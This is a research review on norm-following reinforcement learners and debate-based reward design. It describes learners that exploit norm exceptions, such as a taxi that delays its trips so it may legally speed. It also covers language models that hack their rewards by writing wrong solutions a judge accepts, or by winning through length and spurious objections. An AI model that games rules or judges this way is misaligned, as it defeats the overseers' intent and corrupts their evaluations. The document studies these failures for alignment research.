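Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and wall. A taxi earns 100 points for picking up a passenger and delivering them to a building within 60 steps. At each step it chooses one of four directions and one of two speeds. It loses 1 point for a slow step, half a point for a fast step and 10 points for hitting a wall. The taxi can collect the "red" passenger on the road or the "black" passenger at a parking spot, with a further 5-point penalty for the black passenger because they have to walk there.

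Three norms apply, and the taxi company and the law supply the arguments about them:

- *Do not drive on the pavement.* No argument attacks this norm.
- *Do not speed.* The company's argument that the taxi is late attacks this norm. The law replies that there are no exceptions in the city.
- *Do not stop on the road.* As in the earlier example, taxis are an exception unless there is parking nearby. Here the exception also lapses when the taxi is out of service.

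The learner, which minimized violations before considering reward, trained for two million steps. Alcaraz then observed a run of its learned policy. In the first variant, the taxi broke no norms and scored 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. The taxi is out of service in the morning, so picking up a passenger on the road too early would have been a violation. Its state representation didn't show exactly when morning would turn into day, so it took a step back instead, which lost it the other 2 points.

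The second variant removed the time penalty while the taxi was empty, and added 50 points for picking up the red passenger or 45 for the black one. Early in training, the average reward fell as violations became rarer, because the taxi learned to avoid the red passenger before it had discovered the black one. It eventually reached the optimal score of 140.5 without a violation, but it did so by waiting to carry its passenger until evening, when the speeding exception applied.

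The program treats a taxi as late whenever it is evening and there is a passenger on board, so a taxi that has done nothing all afternoon counts as late, just like one held up by traffic. Picking up and delivering the black passenger earns 145 points, so the taxi lost 4.5 points on the trip, the amount deducted for nine fast steps. Nine slow steps would have lost it 9. If every step was fast, the taxi waited for hours to gain only 4.5 points. In the first variant, each step of waiting would have lost it at least half a point, which is all that a fast step saves.

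This is good evidence that a learner can find and use an exception without being told to look for one. Minimizing violations before considering reward did not prevent this, because speeding in the evening wasn't a violation. The result comes from one small environment with a crude test for lateness, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

In another variant, the program kept the speed limit in force with a probability of 10% even when the exception would have applied, to imitate a human operator overriding the arguments, and the taxi complied. In a further variant, a single pavement tile offered a useful shortcut. The standard taxi didn't take it, but a version that was allowed one expected violation did and earned more.

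### Defining norm avoidance

Alcaraz calls what the taxi did *norm avoidance*, and compares it to people who adopted dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. Someone who wanted a dog anyway did nothing wrong by walking it. The definition therefore has to separate a convenient exception from a contrived one. It counts an action as norm avoidance if the action goes against a norm that has been defeated, unless there is an excuse. There are two possible excuses:

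1. External causes defeated the norm, and there is no way to reach the goal that complies with it.
2. The norm was defeated on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant path would have left it in force.

The thesis's wording requires both excuses to hold, but its verdicts make sense only if one is enough, since they include approval of an agent that itself defeated a norm while helping its neighbours.

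To apply this, a program must decide whether the agent was responsible for defeating a norm. It learns an estimate $Q_D(s,a,n)$, which is 0 if norm $n$ will stay in force after action $a$ in state $s$ and −1 if it will certainly be defeated, assuming that the agent does its best to keep the norm in force from then on. The agent is responsible if some other action $x$ was better in this respect:

$$\exists x \in A(s): \quad Q_D(s,x,n) > Q_D(s,a,n)$$

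where $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in that state. For the hospital robot, pressing the patient's call button gives a value of −1. Carrying on down the corridor gives −0.1, because the patient might call anyway. A robot that presses the button is therefore responsible, and the program remembers this for the rest of the run. If the norm would be defeated whatever the robot did, it is not responsible.

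The measure is so broad that a taxi is responsible for the exception even if it picked up an evening passenger in the ordinary course of its work, because it can always keep the speed limit in force by never carrying a passenger in the evening. The strict inequality is also sensitive to small errors in the learned estimates, which rarely converge exactly. A difference between −0.101 and −0.100 would be enough to make the agent responsible. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for a similar problem with choosing actions, which would help here too.

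### Six cases and three remedies

Alcaraz built test cases that vary in whether the agent defeated the norm, whether there is another, fully compliant way to reach the goal, and whether the agent has a second goal that requires defeating the norm. Two of the eight combinations make no sense, because an agent can't defeat a norm that something else has already defeated. Each of the remaining six cases is a tiny deterministic environment.

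Three methods compete with an ordinary policy that only maximizes reward. *Lex* is the simplest. It narrows down the available actions in order of priority:

1. Minimize violations.
2. Minimize breaches of norms that the agent was responsible for defeating.
3. Maximize reward.

*Lex-C* ("compliant") inserts two priorities before reward, first to reach as many goals as possible and then to comply even with defeated norms. *Lex-O* ("opportunist") has the same order but allows an exception, described below, to the second priority.

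| Case | Situation | Correct behaviour | Methods that get it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car may use the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road | Use the pavement | Reward-optimal, Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 2 | The same, but there is a longer way round | Take the longer way | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 3 | An agent may buy from the national grid if it has used less shared energy than is optimal, so it could cut its use on purpose | Don't create the exception, and don't buy | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
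| 4 | The same, but it uses less because it shares energy with its neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| 5 | A tram may speed when late, and could make itself late by waiting for extra passengers | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 6 | The same, but serving a busy stop is itself a goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

The reward-optimal policy gets one of the six cases right, Lex gets four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. When a method rated two paths equally good, Alcaraz recorded the worse one, so no method got a case right through a lucky tie-break.

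The reward-optimal policy's low score is weaker evidence about norm avoidance than it seems, because that policy ignores norms altogether. By Alcaraz's description of the cases, it breaks the norm outright in cases 3, 4 and 6, for instance by speeding when it isn't late, and exploits an exception only in cases 2 and 5. A fairer comparison would be with a learner that minimizes violations and then maximizes reward, as the taxi did.

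Only case 4 requires Lex-O. One of the agent's goals is to give energy to neighbours, which it can do without violating any norm or breaching one that it has defeated. Under Lex-O, this counts as proof of a legitimate purpose, and the agent is no longer held responsible for the exception. It may then buy energy, which achieves its other goal. Under Lex and Lex-C, the agent shares energy but refuses to buy any. Alcaraz accepts that some people may prefer this, in which case Lex-C is the method that gets all six cases right.

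Lex-O requires more labelling than Lex. A designer has to label the steps that reach a goal, with a separate label for every goal, and for every repetition if the agent can achieve a goal more than once. All three methods also need separate signals for whether the agent complied with each norm and whether the norm was defeated, and they must learn these before they can learn about responsibility. The agent doesn't need to know in advance what its actions will lead to.

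The choice of goal labels matters morally as well as technically, because Lex-O excuses an agent that defeats a norm on the way to any labelled goal. A designer who labels many minor goals therefore gives the agent many excuses. The program also doesn't take into account why the agent pursued a goal, so it treats an agent that shares energy only to be able to buy some afterwards the same as a generous one. Alcaraz thinks artificial agents can't have insincere intentions, but a reward-maximizing learner doesn't need intentions to pick whichever permitted goal provides a useful exception.

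A more practical drawback comes from the order of priorities. Lex-C and Lex-O put compliance with defeated norms above reward, so they use an exception only when they can't reach a goal without it. A taxi that is late through no fault of its own would not speed if it could still deliver its passenger without speeding. This ordering is reasonable for norms about pavements, but it defeats the purpose of exceptions meant to save time.

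The methods take account of the agent's role in a dispute, which no choice of semantics can do. They therefore don't depend on which arguments the semantics accepts. Lex would keep the hospital robot out of the private room even after it had pressed the call button, because entering would breach a norm that the robot was responsible for defeating. The same would hold for a norm left undecided by a manufactured dispute, provided that the program counts undecided norms as defeated. But Lex would also keep out a robot that knocked and was invited in.

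The definitions gave the correct answer in all six cases, which shows that they do what Alcaraz intended in the situations they were written for. The cases use the same factors as the definition, so they do not independently test whether it captures what people object to. They also involve only one agent, and Alcaraz notes that two agents could defeat each other's norms, so that neither is responsible for the exception it uses.

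### Supervisors that restrict actions

Other researchers leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the agent may do. In a design by Neufeld and colleagues, a normative supervisor determines which actions are legal in the current situation and lets the learner choose only among those. In one experiment, the learner is a "vegan" Pac-Man, which must not eat ghosts even though eating them earns points. A self-defence exception allows it to eat an adjacent orange ghost.

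Alcaraz points out that this gives Pac-Man a reason to move next to orange ghosts. The argument is based on the scoring, not on a count of such moves, but it shows that norm avoidance does not depend on penalties. A learner that can't take a forbidden action can still look for situations where it is allowed. If a supervisor blocked the door until the patient called, the hospital robot would still gain by pressing the call button.

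The supervisor uses a defeasible logic, where rules can have exceptions. The logic is skeptical, so if two rules conflict and neither has priority, neither conclusion follows. As with penalties, the effect can be lenient or strict. An unresolved conflict leaves an action legal if the supervisor blocks only what it can prove is forbidden, but illegal if it allows only what it can prove is permitted.

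Alcaraz raises two further problems with this design. The learner tracks only reward, so it doesn't predict when a legal action will lead to a situation where every option is illegal. Once there, it has to choose among illegal actions without having learned which is least bad. Neufeld's later architecture adds an estimate of future violations, which π-NoCCHIO inherited, but Alcaraz reports that Neufeld's agent still committed violations in deadlocks it could have avoided.

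A third design gives the agent a set of moral reasons that it can improve. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and Jahn (2024) add a module based on Horty's theory of reasons. The module contains reasons, such as "someone is in danger, so help them", and their order of priority. It derives the agent's obligations in each state and blocks actions that conflict with them. Within those limits, the agent learns its task from ordinary rewards.

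The agent learns its reasons from feedback. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the design into a "reason-based artificial moral agent". A *moral judge*, either a person or a rule-based program, watches the agent and intervenes only when it breaks an obligation. The judge then sends back the obligation and the fact that gave rise to it. If the hospital robot fetches linen while a patient is lying on the floor, the judge might reply that the fall was a reason to help. The robot adds this reason to its theory, or moves it above the nurse's instruction if it had ranked it lower.

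The judge's feedback is more informative than a numerical reward because it identifies what was wrong with an action, whereas a penalty of −1 shows only that something was wrong. The designer also doesn't need a judgment function, and a large task reward can't outweigh an obligation. However, the agent learns only from its own mistakes, and it can only be as good as its judge.

Conflicts between unranked reasons are still a problem. A module that enforced both obligations would block every action by the doctor with one dose and two patients, while one that enforced only the disjunctive obligation would let the doctor treat either patient. Someone has to choose between these options, just as in the designs that use rewards.

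### An experiment that could distinguish the rules

A test of the semantics needs graphs on which they disagree. The taxi experiment would need only small changes to the graph for the norm against stopping on the road. Three altered versions are enough to distinguish five rules:

- *Mutual attack.* The taxi exception and the parking argument attack each other.
- *Conflicting reports.* One sensor reports that the only free parking space is on the left, and another that it is on the right. These reports attack each other, and both attack the taxi exception.
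- *Unrelated self-attack.* The original graph also contains an argument that attacks only itself.

The table gives the penalty for stopping on the road. It assumes that the program accepts nothing if there is no stable extension.

| Rule | Mutual attack | Conflicting reports | Unrelated self-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Preferred, skeptical | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Preferred, credulous | −1 | −1 | −1 |
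| Stable, skeptical | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Stable, credulous | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each rule has a different row. Two graphs would not be enough, because with two possible penalties each they can distinguish at most four rules. The penalty already affects a visible choice in the grid. A taxi that avoids violations should pick up the black passenger when the penalty is −1. It should pick up the red passenger, worth 5 more points, when the penalty is 0 and the routes are otherwise equal. The original graph should serve as a control, since any difference between the rules there would reveal a bug.

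For a learner with a table of Q-values, however, anyone can work out the best policy from the penalties, so running the experiment would mostly check that the code works. To produce a result that isn't known beforehand, the experiment needs a learner that generalizes, such as a neural network, and disputes that the learner hasn't seen in training. A taxi trained under credulous acceptance might become cautious in every disputed situation, or it might only learn to recognize the arguments it was trained on. Alcaraz warns that π-NoCCHIO may not learn well with deep Q-learning, so researchers would first have to test whether it does, on graphs without cycles.

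The experiment should also separate responding to disputes from causing them. In one condition, disputes would arise at random. In the other, the taxi could trigger them, for example by driving past a faulty sensor. Triggering a dispute would lose the taxi fewer than 5 points, so that doing so might increase its total reward. If disputes became more common in the second condition under grounded semantics but not under credulous preferred semantics, that would be evidence that the taxi had learned to create them because of the rule. Training many taxis from different random starting points would show whether the difference was more than chance.

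Even if the rules produce clearly different behaviour, judging which is better requires a standard from outside the attack graph. The most obvious standard is the judgment of people who don't know which rule trained which taxi. Chaput suggests a *comparative moral Turing test* for AJAR, in which an evaluator reads descriptions of what a machine and a human did and says whether one seems less moral. The same procedure could compare taxis trained under different rules.

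Ideally, some of the graphs would come from a source other than the researchers running the test, who could choose disputes that suit their favourite semantics. One option is to use Alcaraz's algorithm for extracting arguments from data. On a set of 200 ethical decisions, it learned a graph that predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test data. A graph learned from people's decisions would be useful here only if it contained cycles that remain unresolved in some states, which a program can check before training.

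## Training experiments in which a judge picks the winning argument

Researchers can also reward arguments without an attack graph, by having a judge read two competing arguments and pick the better one. The judge can be a person or another model, and the judge's choice determines the reward.

In the example of the doctor with one dose and two patients, grounded semantics accepts neither X nor Y. A judge who has to name a winner might pick X, which then earns 1 while Y earns 0, as if the designer had selected the extension {X}. Best-case scoring would reward both arguments. Because the judge always picks a winner, the designer doesn't need a neutral value for undecided cases. However, the verdict may not match any extension, because a judge can find an argument convincing even though another argument has refuted it. An inconsistent judge can also favour X at one step and Y at the next, which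 brings back the problem of mixing extensions.

When a judge must pick a winner in a close case, something other than the merits decides the verdict. Suppose the judge finds X and Y equally good but picks the longer argument 60% of the time. The longer argument then earns an average reward of 0.6 and the shorter one 0.4, which trains the learner to write more. An attack graph would give both arguments the neutral value, whatever their length. The judge's irrelevant habits therefore affect forced verdicts most in evenly balanced disputes, which include the hardest moral ones.

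### A debate over treatment for sepsis

In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) used a debate to supply part of the reward for a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. They worked from the records of 18,585 hospital patients. Every four hours, the program chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The ordinary reward $r^e$ is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller adjustments during treatment for signs of organ failure.

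They first trained a baseline policy on this reward alone. They then trained a second policy whose treatments had to compete with the baseline's. Two debaters, one for each treatment, take turns revealing facts from the patient's record, such as heart rate, until they have revealed six of the 44 available. The judge sees only those six facts and scores both treatments. The debate reward $r^d$ is 5 if the second policy's treatment scores higher, −5 if it scores lower and 0 if the scores are equal. The total reward at each step is

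$$(1-\lambda)\,r^e + \lambda\,r^d$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the debate. This weight can be larger than it looks. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the difference between a patient's survival and death is worth 15 points. The difference between winning and losing every debate over an average stay of 13 steps is worth 65, before discounting.

The judge called two treatments equally justified only when they were identical, so it picked a winner whenever they differed. The two policies agreed in about 49% of cases at $\lambda = 0.25$ and 35% at $\lambda = 1$. When they disagreed, the judge strongly favoured the policy trained with debate, and more so as $\lambda$ rose. Sukovic and Radanovic report a trade-off between performance and justifiability, but the loss in performance was small. They estimated performance from past patient records alone.

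The judge was a small neural network trained on the assumption that the clinician's treatment was always better justified than a random alternative. Given six randomly chosen facts, it identified the clinician's treatment 65% of the time. This rose to nearly 90% when a trained debater chose the facts to support that treatment.

Sukovic and Radanovic also trained opponents to argue for the wrong treatment. When the debater faced these opponents, the judge's accuracy stayed at about 85% if the debater had trained against an opponent, but fell to 38% if it had trained alone. This is good evidence that adversarial training produces arguments that are harder to refute, which is also the aim of defence in an attack graph. But "justified" here means "what the clinician did", and the experiment contains no moral conflict. A judge trained on the choices of clinicians who disagreed would need some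 way to deal with the disagreement, which Sukovic and Radanovic leave to future research.

### What happens when the critic gets better at winning

Later experiments applied debate training to language models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model plays two roles, writing a solution and then criticizing it. The judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. A four-four split gives each side 1/2, so the rewards preserve some of the judge's indecision.

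Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

The improvement depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious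 objections.

The researchers could tell that the judge was being fooled because mathematics problems have known answers. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), debate converges on the truth only if changes that raise the judge's score also tend to raise factual accuracy. Nobody has an answer key for checking this condition on moral dilemmas.

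### Moral arguments in a self-judged tournament

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a language model directly on moral arguments. They hoped that a model rewarded for arguing well would also judge well.

The researchers used a large model, Gemma-4 31B, to extract 185 candidate dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and to write each as a situation with two duties. A logic solver then checked that the agent could fulfil either duty but not both, as in the doctor's case, and 156 dilemmas passed. The researchers paired each one with five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which gave 780 prompts.

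They trained the much smaller Gemma-4 E4B. For each prompt, it writes eight answers that resolve the dilemma from the assigned framework. The same model then acts as judge and compares all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. It considers 15 aspects of argument quality, but only its overall preference affects the reward. Under its instructions, the judge can declare a tie but should choose a winner if there is any meaningful difference. If the verdict changes when the two answers swap places, the program records a tie.

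The program turns these results into a strength $s_i$ for each answer, using a model in which answer $i$ beats answer $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ is greater than 1, so ties are possible. Two equally strong answers tie with probability $(\nu - 1)/(\nu + 1)$, and a tie brings the two answers' strengths closer together. An answer's reward is its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others. If all 28 comparisons among the eight answers were ties, the rewards would differ only because of length. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds the average of the other seven. The updates apply to the visible answer, not the model's private reasoning.

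The judge compared 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, each in both orders. It declared a tie in 3.6% of pairs, and in another 29.9% its choice depended on which argument came first. Judging each pair only once would have counted those order-dependent pairs as decided. When the judge chose consistently, it agreed with human raters in 78.5% of cases, but in only 55.0% when the raters were nearly evenly split. Training made it less consistent as a judge, and the share of pairs that were tied or order-dependent rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

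The answers became more prescriptive. "Must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. This happened under all five frameworks, and the reward favoured words of obligation more than any other feature of style that the researchers measured. They then tested the model on 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, 1,391 requests for personal advice from ELEPHANT, and 709 fables from MORABLES:

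| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reordered (MoralChoice) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral from five (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the model became decisive but pliable, though the evidence for "pliable" is much weaker. Acceptance of the user's framing rose by only 2.3 points, and the model's tendency to side with the narrator hardly changed. Framing acceptance also rose when Gemma-4 31B scored the same answers, but the rates were so different (54.3% before training and 58.6% after) that the two judges clearly apply very different standards. Training seems to have made the model no harder to sway, and probably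 slightly easier.

Two further runs, one that also trained the private reasoning and one that used synthetic dilemmas, kept most of the gain in consistency. The models from both runs sided with the narrator more often than the main run's model did, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premises available, which are the ones the user supplies. They did not test this explanation, and the effect also occurs without training. Putting four targeted examples in the original model's prompt made it even more consistent on MoralChoice, with only 2.1% of verdicts changing, and raised framing acceptance on ELEPHANT to 29.0%.

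The tournament also provides little evidence about which moral position would win, because all eight competing answers use the same framework, so a Kantian answer is never compared with a utilitarian one. If the two frameworks favour opposite acts, the best answer from each can still earn a high reward. In that respect the training resembles credulous acceptance more than a forced choice between extensions, even though each comparison is meant to produce a winner.

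### Scoring ethics, with room for an unresolved verdict

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, let their judge leave a dispute open. In their system, CHAL, language models with different philosophical outlooks challenge one another's beliefs over several rounds. A separate model, the adjudicator, gives each challenge and each reply a logic score $\sigma_L$ and an ethics score $\sigma_E$, both between 0 and 1. An ethics score of 0 means that the position violates basic moral principles, and 1 means thorough moral reasoning that raises no concerns. The designer chooses the ethical theory behind the score, such as utilitarianism, Kantian duty or care ethics, and the weights $w_L$ and $w_E$, which add up to 1:

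$$\sigma = w_L\sigma_L + w_E\sigma_E$$

The challenge or the reply succeeds if its combined score exceeds the other's by at least a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise the verdict is "unresolved". A defender who loses must weaken the belief under attack, while an unresolved verdict only adds an open question to it. Giovannelli and Kent do all of this through prompts and do not train any model on the verdicts.

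In one exchange about free will, the challenger objected that a neuroscience study had treated all unexplained variation as measurement error. The adjudicator gave the challenger 0.6 for logic and 0.5 for ethics. It gave the defender 0.8 for logic but 0.3 for ethics, because it judged that denying free will undermines moral autonomy. The two criteria had equal weight, so both sides scored 0.55 and the dispute stayed open, even though the defender had answered the objection.

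Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates on free will under each of three adjudicators. The debaters were an empiricist, who relied on evidence from neuroscience, and a supernaturalist, who believed in a non-physical soul. The second column gives shares averaged over the exchanges, and the last two columns count the debates in which each side had the highest performance score.

| Adjudicator | Unresolved exchanges | Empiricist wins | Supernaturalist wins |
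|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 7.8% | 8 | 2 |
| Logic and Kantian ethics, equally | 11.8% | 10 | 0 |
| Kantian ethics only | 73.2% | 2 | 9 |

The last row adds up to 11, presumably because one debate ended in a tie. Under the ethics-only adjudicator, most exchanges stayed open because they had no ethical content. In one that was decided, the supernaturalist's challenge scored 0.9 and the empiricist's reply 0.1, on the grounds that determinism treats people as mechanisms. That ethical objection is a poor guide to whether people have free will. The smart home case has the same problem, because a ranking of values settled the factual question of whether the marijuana use was recreational.

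The performance score would also be risky as a training reward. A defender gets 0.25 for an unresolved exchange and −1 for losing one, so a model with a weak position would gain by steering the debate towards questions that the adjudicator can't settle.

At a threshold of $\tau = 0$, every exchange has a winner, and an exact tie goes to the challenger because the check for the challenge comes first in the definition. A higher threshold leaves more disputes open. These experiments varied the adjudicator's values but not the threshold.

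### Changing the rule for unresolved pairs

None of these experiments compares credulous with skeptical acceptance, so they can't show which would produce better moral arguments. They do show that models trained on a judge's verdicts learn to use whatever persuades that judge, including length and a confident tone. An attack graph removes this incentive only if the learner can't influence which attacks the graph contains. If another language model reads the arguments and decides which attacks to include, the learner is rewarded for persuading that model that an objection fails.

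The tournament could be adapted to compare the rules. Researchers could treat each unresolved pair as a mutual attack, then credit both answers (credulous), credit neither (skeptical), or accept the verdict from one randomly chosen order (forced). Suppose a nuanced answer wins two of its seven comparisons, loses two and leaves three unresolved, while a blunt answer wins three and loses four. If the forced verdicts split evenly, the scores are:

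| Rule | Nuanced answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 5/7 | 3/7 |
| Forced | 3.5/7 | 3/7 |
| Skeptical | 2/7 | 3/7 |

Credulous credit could train a model to be vague, because it favours answers that are hard to beat. Skeptical credit favours answers that win outright and could make the model even more categorical than the published run did. To test this on real moral conflict, the researchers would also have to let answers from different frameworks compete.

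## Experiments on how people judge conflicting arguments

A designer who wants the reward to reflect human moral judgment could choose the semantics that best matches people's verdicts. Since 2010, researchers have looked for the best match by showing people small sets of arguments and asking which ones they accept. Nearly all these arguments are about facts, such as whether a car will stop. The best-matching semantics also differs between experiments.

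### Confidence after a refuted objection

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, studied *reinstatement*, where an argument becomes acceptable again because another argument defeats its attacker. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person read six sets of three arguments, such as:

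- **A**: the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- **B**: the battery is new today, so it is working.
- **C**: the garage was closed today, so the battery is not new.

The participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with A alone, then with A and B, and finally with all three. The average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B appeared, then rose to 5.2 when C appeared, recovering about 63% of the drop. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics all accept A once C has defeated B, just as if B had never come up, so none of them predicts that the rating would stay below 5.9.

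Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people set their doubts aside for the sake of the experiment until an explicit objection reminds them of others. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, using three online experiments with 130 people each, some of whom dropped out. The first repeated the original procedure and got similar results, with average ratings of 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 with all three arguments. Showing all three arguments at once should have raised the final rating if the surprise of an objection caused the shortfall, but the rating was 5.12. Telling people beforehand, in general terms, what could go wrong should have lowered A's initial rating, but it raised the ratings at both stages, and recovery was still incomplete. The shortfall therefore seems real, but its cause is unclear.

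C may not have fully defeated B. When 18 other people rated B's conclusion, the average was 5.1 for B alone and 4.1 with C, close to the middle of the scale. Anyone who thinks the battery might still be working has good reason to doubt A somewhat. If a robot's training reward matched these ratings, it would fall slightly after every objection to the robot's conduct, even a refuted one.

### One-way and mutual attacks

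Rahwan and colleagues then gave 47 other people examples of either simple reinstatement or a floating version, in which two conflicting arguments each defeat B (the four-argument graph from the discussion of floating conclusions). In one floating example, A is the argument that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying, and B is that Cody is a bird and so flies. One reply to B is that Cody is a rabbit and therefore not a bird, and the other is that Cody is a cat and therefore not a bird. A is undecided under grounded semantics but skeptically accepted under preferred semantics.

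Confidence in A recovered about equally in both groups. Whether participants preferred one of the conflicting replies to the other also made no detectable difference. Rahwan and colleagues conclude that the results favour preferred over grounded semantics and, more tentatively, skeptical over credulous acceptance. With only about two dozen people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

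A more serious problem is that participants may not have interpreted the attacks as the researchers intended. *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) tested this with 27 students and 14 experts in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts read the intended one-way attacks as one-way, and most people took them to be mutual. The mutual reading is natural because "the battery is working" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other.

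If all the attacks are mutual, neither grounded nor skeptical preferred semantics accepts A in either version of the task. The Cody graph, for example, gains a preferred extension in which Cody is a bird. Both semantics would then predict the same result for both groups, so the similar recovery would not be evidence against grounded semantics. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues add that mutual attacks could explain why confidence recovered only partly.

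### Judging three graphs after a discussion

For their main experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments that people in these checks had mostly read as intended. They tested 130 students in Luxembourg, in groups of three to five. Each student marked every argument as "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed the answers with the group, and then answered again alone. The researchers included the discussion because earlier studies had found that group discussion helps people with logic puzzles.

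In one floating case, a 1972 encyclopedia says that amylase is an enzyme, and a 2006 article says that it is not. Two studies from 2011 correct the article, but one calls amylase a biologically active enzyme and the other calls it an inactive one. Grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided. Preferred semantics and CF2, which evaluates a graph one component at a time, accept the encyclopedia's argument and reject the article's.

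The students' final answers on those two arguments always matched preferred semantics and CF2, and never matched grounded semantics. For arguments about a calculation tool, 97.5% of answers matched preferred semantics and CF2, and 2.5% matched grounded semantics. For news reports, the figures were 67.5% and 27.5%. One of the news arguments claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion, which some students may have rejected simply because it was implausible.

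Another 25 students judged three arguments that attacked one another in a ring. Each of the three also attacked B, and B attacked A. CF2 rejects B and accepts A, because B is defeated whichever argument in the ring is accepted. Grounded and preferred semantics leave every argument undecided. The final answers on A and B matched CF2 in 56% of cases, the other two semantics in 12%, and none of the three in 32%. This is some evidence against Bench-Capon's view that an odd ring discredits every argument in it, since most students let the ring defeat B.

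*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same students' answers more fully and gave reasons for caution. Before the discussion, only 40% of the answers on A and B matched CF2, and 22% matched preferred semantics. Some students may later have conformed to the majority in their group. The 25 students belonged to only five groups, so their final answers weren't independent, although the statistical tests assumed they were.

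The students had also drawn the attacks as they understood them, and a slim majority added an attack from A back to B. With that attack, A can defend itself against B, so {A} is the only preferred extension, and preferred semantics would accept A and reject B, just as CF2 does. Guillaume and colleagues reply that students don't seem to have based their verdicts on their drawings. Across all three graphs, CF2 predicted 72.4% of final answers when applied to the intended graphs, but only 63.6% when applied to each student's own drawing. Preferred semantics predicted 63.4% from the drawings, so the two are practically tied when applied to what the students drew.

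### Twelve graphs on a treasure island

*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used a fictional island to keep background knowledge from affecting the answers. The islanders say where treasure lies and whom not to trust, and each attack consists of one islander calling another untrustworthy. The 61 students again discussed their answers in small groups, but this time they could see a diagram of the attacks. The 12 graphs contained 60 arguments in total, and each student judged six graphs.

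The table shows how often each semantics predicted the final answers. The 49 "coherent" students followed basic rules, such as rejecting an argument after accepting one of its attackers, in more than 80% of their answers. Of these students, 27 gave at least one coherent answer that differed from the prediction of grounded semantics. Stage2, in the last row, applies stage semantics to one component at a time.

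| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 coherent students | 27 who departed from grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Stage2 | 68.4% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

Grounded semantics and CF2 predicted the students' answers best overall, with no significant difference between them. But grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" every time would match it in about 80% of cases. Cramer and Guillaume think that many students chose "undecided" whenever there was any reason for doubt. CF2 was the best predictor for the other 27 students. Grounded semantics was bound to do worse for them, because the researchers had selected those students for departing from it, but this doesn't explain why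 CF2 also did better than preferred semantics.

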